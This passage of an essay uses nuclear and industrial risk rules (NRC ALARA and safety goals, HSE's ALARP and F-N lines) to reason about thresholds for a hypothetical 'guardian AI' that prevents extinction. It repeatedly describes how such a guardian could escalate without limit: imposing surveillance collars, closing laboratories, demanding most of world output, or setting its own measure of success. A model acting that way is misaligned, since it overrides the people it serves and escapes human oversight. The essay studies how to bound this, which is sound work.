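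In 2015, three petitions asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, to abandon the model, and some also asked it to remove ALARA. The NRC refused in 2021, explaining that ALARA requires companies to take reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, not to reach an absolute minimum. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The order claimed that they "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

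In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC would keep the linear model of dose and risk because it found no consensus alternative that was ready for use in regulation. It would remove ALARA, however, because companies had often applied it "without a reasonable stopping point". The test of reasonableness had gradually turned into an expectation that companies should use any available means of reducing dose.

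The NRC's best evidence for this is that companies will generally pay significantly more than the NRC's own figure to avoid a given dose, though the amounts vary widely. Zhang gives the NRC's figure as $5,200 per person-rem, where a rem is 10 millisieverts. If the cancer risk is 5 per cent per sievert, as the British nuclear regulator assumes, this works out at about $10 million for each death averted, and many companies were apparently paying considerably more.

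A "graded approach" would replace ALARA, requiring companies to do more as doses approach the limit. Nuclear News describes a possible set of steps: radiation training at an expected 1 millisievert a year, individual monitoring at 5, and special arrangements at the limit of 50. Below the limit, a company could use cost-benefit analysis to show that a protective measure wasn't worthwhile. It could also let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the worker's five-year average stayed below that limit. Companies would not have to analyse doses to the public projected to be under 0.25 millisieverts a year.

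The NRC also considered a simpler "go/no-go" system, in which a company would only have to show that doses were below a fixed limit. It decided that the science did not support this, because nobody has established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The steps in the graded approach are therefore administrative choices. This is relevant to a guardian AI because no probability of extinction is harmless either. A regulator can still choose a point at which to require less, but it has to justify that choice by cost and practicality.

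The NRC's diagnosis may not be impartial, since the President had ordered it to reconsider ALARA and many of those who agree with it work in the nuclear industry. According to Zhang, Chanese Forté's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, told reporters that the change had no technical or practical basis. But Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who approves of ALARA at its core, told Nuclear News that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it.

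The NRC's savings estimate is hard to reconcile with its claim that excessive caution has stifled innovation, though that claim may be true. The NRC expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if power reactors received all of that, each would save only about $100,000 a year, and Bahadori thought that higher pay for worried workers could easily cancel it out. The savings may be small because ALARA was never very expensive, or because companies will carry on as before, which the proposal allows.

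The episode is moderately good evidence for the third complaint. The NRC says its 2021 description of ALARA remains true, so the written rule already had a stopping point, and many companies went past it anyway. It is unclear whether the new rule will do better. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, favours the graded approach but was not convinced that some of the changes "aren't just a different type of subjectivity".

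The rule is not yet final. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials still expected in March to meet the executive order's deadline of 23 November 2026. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final radiation rule.

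### The same sum for everyone alive

A guardian could apply the British formula directly. Take a measure that cuts the yearly probability of human extinction by 1 in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive and $V$ at £2 million, its yearly benefit is

$$8.2 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £16.4 \text{ billion}$$

That is £2 per person, which doesn't seem unreasonable. With a disproportion factor of 10, the guardian could refuse the measure only if it cost more than £164 billion a year.

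By the same arithmetic, a cut of one percentage point is worth £164 trillion, or £20,000 per person, but world output is only about £90 trillion a year, or £11,000 per person. The calculation fails because $V$ comes from what people would pay for small reductions in risk out of their ordinary incomes, and nobody can pay more than they have. $V$ is also a British figure, and average incomes worldwide are about a quarter of British ones. If $V$ fell in proportion, the same cut would be worth about £41 trillion. There are good moral reasons for the British practice of using one value for rich and poor alike, but it means that $V$ doesn't measure what the world could spend.

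HSE's rule that a firm's ability to pay is irrelevant makes this worse. The rule makes sense for competing companies, because if one can't afford to operate safely, another can take its place, but no competitor can take over from a civilization that its own precautions have bankrupted.

Still, a guardian that follows the formula and counts only people now alive will eventually stop reducing the risk. The table uses the earlier example of a guardian that cuts the risk tenfold at each step. The last column adds future people, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size. With lifespans of about 80 years, that makes roughly 100 trillion further lives.

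| Yearly extinction risk, before and after | Yearly benefit, counting people now alive | Yearly benefit, counting 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | £15 trillion | £180,000 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | £1.5 trillion | £18,000 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | £150 billion | £1,800 trillion |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | £15 billion | £180 trillion |

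Suppose the next available measure always costs £1 billion a year and removes all the remaining risk. With a factor of 1, a guardian that counts only living people stops when the risk is about 1 in 16 million. If it also counts future people, it continues until the risk is about 1 in 200 billion. Before reaching that level, it would find almost any sacrifice proportionate. Even without any bias towards safety, the last step in the table would justify spending twice the world's output.

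It isn't obvious that future people belong in the formula. Someone who is never born is not a fatality in HSE's sense, and $V$ comes from what living people would pay to protect themselves. A designer could also discount the future. If people born later count for 1.5 per cent less with each year, everyone who will ever be born counts for less than 7 billion people today, and the benefits in the middle column less than double. But at that rate, one death now outweighs almost 3 million deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend morally. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than 8.2 billion deaths will want to give the future more weight, and then ALARP alone leads the guardian to escalate.

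### Costs that fall on other people

In the Edwards case, the Coal Board itself would have paid to secure the roadway. A guardian's interventions mostly burden other people, and much of that burden isn't financial. Bostrom's surveillance collars would cost roughly £105 per person per year. At £2 million a life, they pass the test with a disproportion factor of 1 if they cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 19,000. With a factor of 10, a cut of about 1 in 190,000 is enough.

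These figures leave out the burden of wearing the collar, which is the main objection to it. If each person would need £10,000 a year to put up with it, the required cut rises to about 1 in 200, again with a factor of 1. I made up the £10,000, and there is no agreed figure to use instead. Economists can ask people what they would pay for a slightly safer road, but asking what they would accept for the permanent loss of private conversation is much harder, and some would refuse any amount. If the guardian leaves freedom out of the formula because it has no price, the effect is the same as valuing it at zero.

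The bias towards safety also has the wrong effect here. It corrects for a company's reluctance to spend its own money, but a guardian has no such reluctance, and its only job is to prevent catastrophes. Multiplying the benefits by 10 would push it further in a direction it already favours. The burden of proof would also fall on the wrong party. If an intervention goes ahead unless someone shows a gross disproportion, the public has to prove that its freedoms are worth keeping. Putting the burden on the guardian, as the party that wants to impose a sacrifice on others, would be closer to the purpose of Edwards.

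If a firm could not achieve the essence of its business without a certain design, HSE can't reject the design in a way that stops the business. It can only ask how to reduce the risks of running it. A guardian might easily have no such limit, and could then close a virology institute whose essential work is studying dangerous viruses. The guardian would also have to count any new danger created by its own precautions, as British operators must when a safety measure transfers risk to someone else.

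The guardian also has little established good practice to start from. Partial standards exist for some of the hazards it would manage, such as those for high-security laboratories, but no industry has a record of preventing the end of civilization, and no group of stakeholders has agreed on what counts as reasonable effort. HSE's inspectors treat a lack of good practice and the possibility of disaster as separate reasons to use formal ALARP methods, including cost-benefit analysis. A guardian would therefore depend most on these methods in the conditions where their calculations are least reliable.

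### What a lower cut-off would repair

A lower cut-off, like Britain's broadly acceptable boundary, seems to solve the problem of escalation. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE set the disproportion factor $F$ at zero for operators below that boundary, provided that they followed good practice. Those operators could then refuse a measure if it had any cost, though HSE still wanted them to consider "obvious and cheap measures".

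The legal duty nevertheless continues there. This works in Britain because the company holds the duty, while an inspector with limited time decides when to enforce it. A guardian would hold both roles. If its designers left the duty in place below the threshold $t$, as the law does, no separate inspector would decide when it had done enough, and it would keep reducing the risk towards 1 in 200 billion. The guardian's cut-off would therefore have to end the duty altogether.

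Even then, the cut-off would only determine where the guardian stops. Suppose $t$ is 1 in a million and the estimated risk is 1.1 in a million. Removing the excess, a chance of 1 in 10 million, is worth £1.6 billion a year if the guardian counts only the living and £20 trillion if it counts 100 trillion future people. In the second case, it could demand more than a fifth of the world's output to reduce the risk to $t$, and then nothing more. For an industrial plant near the lower boundary, this drop in what can be demanded is small, because the remaining benefits are small and the disproportion factor has already fallen towards 1.

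To avoid the jump, a guardian would need a separate ceiling on what it may take from people, one that does not rise with the number of lives in the calculation. Below $t$, it could still take the equivalent of HSE's obvious and cheap measures, such as telling a laboratory that a freezer has a broken seal.

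## Nuclear safety goals and how they become numbers for a plant

In 1986 the NRC adopted two safety goals in ordinary language and tied each to a small fraction of the risks people already face. No American regulation sets a maximum probability that a reactor accident will kill someone who lives nearby. NRC staff later used target frequencies for events inside a reactor as substitutes for those fractions. A guardian AI would need a similar conversion, because the harm it is supposed to prevent has never happened and nobody can learn its frequency by counting cases.

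### Two goals and a thousandth part

Until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating how likely a reactor was to have a severe accident. Regulators imagined certain bad accidents and used pessimistic assumptions to calculate an upper bound on their consequences. The Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident probabilities by combining the failure rates of parts, people and safety systems. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the President's commission on the accident urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the seven years of drafts, workshops and trials that followed.

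The first of the two goals is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The second is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or less than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

"Significant" is vague, so the NRC added two numerical health objectives. For an average person near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

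Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, a survey of national nuclear bodies, give the usual numerical versions as 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. These imply background risks of 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer:

$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} \qquad\qquad 0.001 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

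In a town of 10,000 people with average risks, other accidents kill about 5 people a year and cancer kills about 20. A reactor that only just met both objectives would add one prompt death every 200 years and one cancer death every 50 years.

The NRC set the 0.1 per cent by judgement rather than calculation. It considered the fraction low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about the risk, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Dutch officials used the same method for their individual-risk limit but set the fraction at 1 per cent. The American figures fall on either side of Britain's broadly acceptable boundary of 1 in a million.

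The numerical objectives also match the written goals only loosely. The societal goal compares the risk from reactors with the risk from coal and other competing power sources, but the cancer objective that is supposed to express it uses the cancer risk from other causes as the benchmark.

### What the goals count

The NRC does not use the objectives as licensing standards. In 1990 it said risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, wanted to use the goals to judge the regulations themselves. Under the committee's approach, the rules are strict enough if the plants built under them meet the goals as a class.

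The safety goals do affect which improvements the NRC requires at existing plants. Once a plant has adequate protection, the NRC may impose a further improvement only if it would substantially increase protection and its costs are justified. Staff use the goals to screen such proposals before doing a full cost-benefit analysis. The goals therefore restrain the regulator as well as the industry, just as a guardian AI's threshold is meant to restrain the guardian. Under the 1983 trial version, staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met every objective. That version also removed an earlier requirement that societal risks be as low as reasonably achievable.

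The NRC compares the objectives with mean estimates of risk. Suppose analysts think there is a nine in ten chance that some accident has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a one in ten chance that it is really 1 in 1,000. The most likely value is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-5} + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 in 9,000. Nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic possibility. A mean therefore penalizes ignorance to some extent, though the NRC warned its staff that they would still have to understand where the uncertainty came from. For a guardian the effect would be much larger. If it gives even a 1 in 1,000 chance to a theory on which civilization is in serious danger, that theory can dominate $\hat{p}$, and more research into ordinary hazards will not bring the estimate down.

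The prompt-death objective covers people within 1 mile of the site boundary, where the danger is greatest. If nobody lives there, analysts assume someone lives 1 mile away. The cancer objective covers people within 10 miles. The trial version used 50 miles, which covers 25 times the area, so many distant people at low risk would have lowered the average risk. The advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk, whatever its wording, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. It permits one cancer death every five years if 100,000 people live within 10 miles, and two a year if a million do.

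Neither objective covers land contamination, so an accident that killed nobody but left a city uninhabitable would not count against either. In 1997 NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major harm to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. The 2011 accident at Fukushima reopened the question. The advisory committee favoured looking into changes to the framework, with three members dissenting, but the Commission chose only to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. It said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as the protection of health and safety.

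This would be a serious omission in a guardian's goals, since a catastrophe can permanently wreck civilization while leaving most people alive. Other countries have partly avoided it by choosing a different event to count. According to Gordon and colleagues, Canada defines a large release as one that forces people to relocate long-term or that contains more than a set amount of caesium-137, a long-lived contaminant. Canadian regulators can therefore account for lost land without putting a price on it.

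### From deaths to events inside the reactor

The risk of death for someone living near a plant depends on the reactor, but also on the wind, the local roads and how quickly people evacuate. The NRC wanted a measure that described the plant alone.

The NRC's first attempt failed. Its 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". Staff suggested defining it as a release that could kill at least one person off site. In 1990 the Commission thought this guideline was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. By 1993 NRC staff had found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives, and the NRC gave up on defining the term. To see how the guideline could be so much stricter, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and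 a release would kill one of them. Each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the victim. At one release in a million years, each person's yearly risk is 1 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than the objective.

The replacement was large early release frequency, the expected number of major releases per reactor-year that happen before people nearby can effectively evacuate. Staff set the guideline at 1 in 100,000, the value that existing risk assessments suggested would keep prompt deaths within the objective. If $q$ is the probability that such a release kills the average person within a mile, the two figures are consistent when

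$$10^{-5} \times q \le 5 \times 10^{-7}, \quad \text{so} \quad q \le \frac{1}{20}$$

This is not wildly optimistic, because the wind carries radioactive material over only some of the surrounding area.

One step further back is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the core. Its benchmark is 1 in 10,000. A plant exactly at that level meets the release guideline if no more than one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release:

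$$10^{-4} \times \frac{1}{10} = 10^{-5}$$

The same benchmark meets the cancer objective if an average core damage accident gives people within 10 miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer, since 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 50 is 2 in a million.

The core damage figure came before the goal of no significant additional risk, although the numbers seem to follow from that goal when laid out like this. The advisory committee used 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale melting of fuel in 1980. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, proposed the same figure for serious damage to the core, so that the country would see an accident like Three Mile Island only once in several decades. With 250 reactors, for example, that rate would mean one such accident every 40 years. The Commission included the figure in its drafts, left it out of the 1986 policy and brought it back in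 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". Its agreement with the health objectives still has some value as a check on a number that engineers already favoured.

### The advisory committee's version

The committee's 1980 proposal was more elaborate than the policy that followed. Each rule had two numbers, an upper limit beyond which a plant was unacceptable and a lower goal. The limit for delayed cancer deaths was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the goal was 2. A large reactor generates somewhat less than that much electricity in a year. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant producing the same 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill between 10 and 200 people. The limits on early deaths were five times stricter than those on delayed cancer deaths.

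Cost-effectiveness determined whether an operator had to do more than the limits and goals required. The committee tentatively proposed that an operator should spend up to \$1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to \$5 million to avert an early death. To avert damage to property and resources, the operator should spend up to twice the expected loss, partly because some losses cannot be quantified.

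The proposal also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one death counts as 1, but 100 deaths in a single accident count as

$$100^{1.2} \approx 251$$

For the extinction of 8.2 billion people, the exponent multiplies the weight of each death by about 96. That is more weight than individual risk gives, but it is still based on the number of people killed and leaves out future generations.

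The NRC's final policy was simpler because it had no upper limit, cost test or exponent. For a guardian, though, an upper limit paired with a lower goal would be more useful than a single threshold, because the pair creates a middle zone. The guardian would act firmly above the limit, take only measures that clearly justified their burden between the limit and the goal, and take no further measures below the goal.

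### New reactors, Part 53 and the 2026 draft guide

By 1990 the industry had set itself a stricter core damage target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for new designs. The NRC applauded the commitment but refused to base new requirements on it. That refusal is the opposite of the drift in dose targets that Britain's nuclear review described. A guardian's overseers could likewise refuse to lower $t$ merely because the guardian had got below it.

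Practice still varies widely between countries. Gordon and colleagues found that 1 in 100,000 is a common benchmark for core damage, but that the Netherlands sets a legal limit of 1 in a million and the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. The American figures remain objectives rather than legal limits.

Core damage frequency also has the technical weakness of presupposing a solid core. Some molten-salt reactors use fuel that is already liquid, so melting does not indicate damage. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules, known as Part 53, that would suit any type of reactor. NRC staff proposed requiring each applicant to show that its plant met the two health objectives, which would have made the goals conditions for a licence for the first time.

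White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, objected that the staff's proposed requirement would in effect force every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, even where another method could show that the plant was safe. The Commissioners rejected the requirement. Under the revised proposal, an applicant would propose its own comprehensive risk metric, a measure of the plant's overall risk, and show that the plant satisfied it. White considered such a metric useful only alongside other requirements, such as dose limits.

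The NRC published the final Part 53 rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March, and it took effect on 29 April. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the existing routes to a licence. Forty years after its policy statement, the NRC is still working out what to measure. On 20 August it issued a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on ways of developing the metrics and their targets that would be acceptable to its staff. A Part 53 applicant can propose its own measure of success, which the NRC must approve. If a guardian AI could do the same, somebody else would have to approve its measure.

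### Added risk and total risk

All these goals limit the risk that a plant adds. Other dangers enter only as a yardstick, and the NRC has no duty to reduce them. A guardian threshold limits the total. When the probabilities are small, the total is roughly

$$\hat{p} \approx b + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n$$

where $b$ is the natural risk of catastrophe and each $a_i$ is the risk that one human activity adds. A rule in the NRC's style would keep every $a_i$ below 0.1 per cent of $b$. It would never limit the number of activities, and a thousand of them at their maximum would double the total.

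A cap on the total has the reverse problem, because a guardian cannot reach a threshold below $b$ by controlling people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a supervolcano causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, or about 1 in a million a year. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is close to the sense of catastrophe used here. If he is right, a guardian with $t$ at 1 in 10 million would keep intervening even in a world with no dangerous technology, until it had learned to prevent eruptions.

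It might be better to limit only the risk from human activities, or to treat natural hazards as a separate task with its own limits on what the guardian may do. The NRC's added-risk approach also suits the risk the guardian itself creates, because the guardian is a new and hazardous installation.

The NRC's societal goal is harder to apply to a guardian AI. It makes sense for reactors because a country that finds them too dangerous can generate electricity in other ways, but there is no competing civilization to compare with this one.

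### A tenth of a per cent of what?

The NRC could set its safety goals at 0.1 per cent of the background risk of death from accidents and cancer because statisticians count those deaths. There is no such count for human extinction, so its background risk has to be estimated by argument.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the natural extinction rate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant yearly probability $\mu$ of ending the species, the chance of surviving that long would be about $e^{-200{,}000\mu}$. That chance is 10 per cent if $\mu$ is 1 in 87,000, and lower if $\mu$ is higher. They concluded that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they put it below 1 in 870,000.

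Ord's own estimate for all sources of existential catastrophe is far higher, at 1 in 6 over the next century. Spread evenly over the years, that is

$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{1/100} \approx \frac{1}{550}$$

| Background | Yearly probability | 0.1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, from the record of *Homo sapiens* | below 1 in 87,000 | below 1 in 87 million |
| Natural extinction, from the record of the genus *Homo* | below 1 in 870,000 | below 1 in 870 million |
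| Existential catastrophe from all sources, by Ord's estimate | about 1 in 550 | about 1 in 550,000 |

Under the same rule, the thresholds in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 160, and those in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 1,600. The true gap could be wider, because the natural figures are upper bounds. Ord's figure is a considered judgement, and other careful people would give very different ones.

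Ord's total is a poor baseline in any case. It makes the guardian's threshold more lenient as the world becomes more dangerous, and it consists mostly of the hazards that the guardian is supposed to reduce. If the guardian brought the total down to 1 in 550,000 and somebody then recalculated the threshold, it would become 1 in 550 million. The NRC avoids this circularity by comparing reactors with *other* accidents, but its baseline can also shift for reasons unrelated to reactors. American statistics count most drug overdoses as accidents, so if the NRC updated its figures, an overdose epidemic would raise the risk of death that a reactor may impose on people living nearby.

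The natural extinction rate at least does not depend on what people do, but it gives no reason to choose 0.1 per cent of it instead of 10 per cent or all of it. The NRC chose 0.1 per cent for nuclear plants on the grounds that people living nearby would feel no special concern about so small an addition to risks they knew. Hardly anybody has a feeling for a 1 in 87,000 chance of natural extinction, so the NRC's reason does not support using a thousandth of that rate.

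### Sabotage and other deliberate acts

From the trial version of 1983 onwards, the goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The NRC said it had no basis for measuring these risks but intended to do "everything necessary" to keep them very low. France makes a similar exception today. Its core damage limit for new plants covers technical failures, human failures and hazards such as earthquakes, but Gordon and colleagues note that it excludes malicious acts.

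Sabotage would be hard to quantify even with more data. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A saboteur who knows the plant will disable both, so the probability of losing both depends almost entirely on whether anyone tries. That likelihood changes with politics and with the defences themselves, because attackers look for what defenders have neglected.

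A reactor regulator can set deliberate acts aside because it still has plenty of accidents to assess, but a guardian AI can't. Ord estimates that human activities account for more than 99.9 per cent of total existential risk this century, and that engineered pandemics, which somebody could start on purpose, carry a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe over the same period. If the guardian's threshold excluded deliberate acts, it would cover only part of the guardian's task. Telling the guardian to do everything necessary about the rest would give it the kind of unlimited instruction that a threshold is meant to prevent.

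American nuclear security rules describe an attacker of a certain strength, called the "design basis threat", and require a plant to be able to defend itself against that attacker. This avoids having to estimate how often such attackers turn up. A guardian's designers could similarly specify the size, money and skills of the groups that must be unable to cause a catastrophe. This would give the guardian a point at which to stop improving its defences, but it would not produce a probability to compare with $t$.

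### Counting precursors

The most useful part of the American system for a guardian AI is probably its practice of measuring an earlier event when the final harm is too rare to observe. Engineers can learn from several real core-damage accidents, but there is no past case of human extinction to study.

Take an engineered virus, with invented numbers. Say that a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory once in 100 years, that 1 escape in 100 becomes a pandemic nobody can control, and that 1 such pandemic in 1,000 destroys civilization. The yearly risk is then

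$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

Records of laboratory accidents and past outbreaks can help estimate the first two factors. The third is little better than a guess, and if it is actually 1 in 10, the risk is 100 times higher. For reactors, the corresponding step, from a release to deaths, relies on models of weather and radiation whose parts scientists can test separately. Precursors therefore confine a guardian's ignorance about the end of the chain to one factor that people can debate openly, and they give outsiders something to check.

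A guardian could even treat the precursor as a harm in itself. The NRC did something similar in 1986, when it adopted the objective that no severe core damage should occur at an American plant, partly because such accidents erode public confidence even if no one dies. If a guardian aimed to keep the chance of an uncontrollable pandemic below 1 in 10,000 a year, people could understand the target, and it would be worth meeting even if no pandemic could end civilization.

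The advisory committee sensibly said that such substitutes should be consistent with the goal above them, simplify it, and not be so strict that they amount to a new policy. The large release guideline unintentionally broke the last rule. If a guardian's targets were too strict in the same way, it could close hundreds of laboratories that its threshold would have allowed to stay open.

The committee also wanted separate targets for preventing core damage and for containing it. In 1980 it doubted that anyone could confidently show a frequency of fuel melting much below 1 in 10,000, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, so it wanted containment to provide the rest of the safety. A guardian with a target only for laboratory escapes might keep tightening controls on laboratories and neglect vaccines, even though vaccines restrict people far less.

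This approach works best for hazards that develop through stages. Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery, has almost no stages. A guardian AI would have no equivalent of core damage to count between the purchase of the materials and the explosion, so it would have to count people who buy ordinary items such as batteries.

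## Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

Suppose two hazardous plants each kill one person a year on average. One has an accident every year that kills one person, and the other has an accident once in 500 years that kills 500. If the same number of people live around each plant, their average individual risk is the same. Regulators who want to treat the plants differently plot the maximum permitted frequency of accidents against their size. This limit becomes stricter as accidents get larger, so it seems closer than the other industrial criteria to what a guardian AI needs, and extending it to the whole human population may seem natural.

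### Farmer's line and the F-N curve

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version of this limit for reactors in 1967. The larger an accident's release of radioactivity, the rarer it had to be. According to the NRC's history, Farmer measured the release in curies of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that collects in the thyroid gland. Beattie (1975) applied Farmer's limit to the choice of reactor sites, calculated the highest risk to any individual from a reactor that met it, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

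A release of iodine harms more people near a city than on a remote coast. An F-N curve therefore puts deaths along the bottom of the graph instead of curies. Its height at $N$ is the yearly frequency, $F$, of all accidents that kill $N$ or more people. Take an invented chemical site with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency | Yearly frequency of at least that many deaths |
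|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00111 (about 1 in 900) |
| Explosion | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 (about 1 in 9,100) |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) |

Adding up the yearly accident frequencies from the largest accident to the smallest, moving left, produces a curve shaped like a staircase. It is flat at 0.00001 between 200 deaths and 20, then rises to 0.00011 between 20 and 2, and to 0.00111 for the smallest accidents. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number by ten. The height at 10 deaths is 0.00011, so this site should have an accident that kills 10 or more people about once in 9,100 years.

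A regulator then adds a criterion line, and the site passes if its curve never goes above the line. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, write a straight line as

$$C(N) = \frac{L}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $L$ is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. On the logarithmic graph the line has a slope of $-\alpha$.

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. If the line allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 1,000 years, it allows one with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years. Each would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, so the line gives expected deaths the same weight at every accident size. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer than the smaller one, so its permitted average toll is a tenth as high. The steeper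 line therefore treats 100 deaths at once as worse than 100 separate deaths.

The choice of slope matters even for ordinary plants. The British line is roughly $0.01/N$ and the Dutch one is $0.001/N^2$. The invented site's curve is below the British line by a factor of four to five at each step. It is above the Dutch line by a factor of 44 at 20 deaths and 400 at 200 deaths, although the explosion and the toxic cloud each have an expected toll of 0.002 deaths a year.

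### Where the British line came from

Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, is inhabited and has large industrial installations. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, HSE's study of the area began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery. Nussey (1992) describes two public inquiries, at which HSE gave evidence on individual and societal risk.

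After the study led to safety improvements, HSE calculated that the chance of an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the remaining risk was only just tolerable.

In 1991 an official committee on the transport of dangerous substances turned this decision into a line. It took the just tolerable level at Canvey to be 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths and chose a slope of −1, with no extra allowance for people's aversion to large accidents. In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above the same 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, this is ten times as strict as the committee's line. HSE traced the new figure to Canvey as well, and didn't mention the change in its account of the criterion.

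The line therefore rests on one political decision about one group of installations, most of which already existed. HSE is stricter about proposed housing near a chemical works, because refusing permission costs much less than altering what people have already built. The line has also had limited force. In guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE called it the only adopted British criterion for societal risk, but said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were purely societal. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) notes that companies often read HSE's 2001 document as guidance for industry, although it only explains how HSE regulates.

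### The Thames Barrier and a programme of reactors

HSE compared Canvey with other disasters that the country had already decided to guard against. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. This was also the predicted chance of an air crash in Britain that killed 500 or more people. HSE inferred from these rough comparisons that when people have little choice about a hazard, they will tolerate a chance of major disaster of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, though they want it to be 1 in 5,000 if possible. They might reasonably demand a lower figure for a hazard they can decline, such as nuclear power.

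A guardian AI would deal both with risks that nobody chose, such as supervolcanoes, and with risks that people can choose whether to create, such as a dangerous engineered virus.

HSE thought that Canvey should be compared with a whole national programme of reactors rather than a single plant, because any of the reactors could have the accident. It considered a reactor accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together were about as likely as the Canvey installations to cause hundreds of deaths. In 1988 HSE had suggested that a whole programme should have no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. Divided equally, that limit allows each reactor a chance of 1 in 200,000 a year if there are 20 reactors, or 1 in 500,000 if there are 50.

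By 1992 HSE had abandoned a fixed limit on the programme's total risk, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing companies would propose new stations one at a time. It decided to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant and leave the total to a broad judgement about the benefits of nuclear power. This is practical, but it has the same gap as the American limits on added risk. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum number of reactors, but no particular plant would ever be the one that exceeded that maximum.

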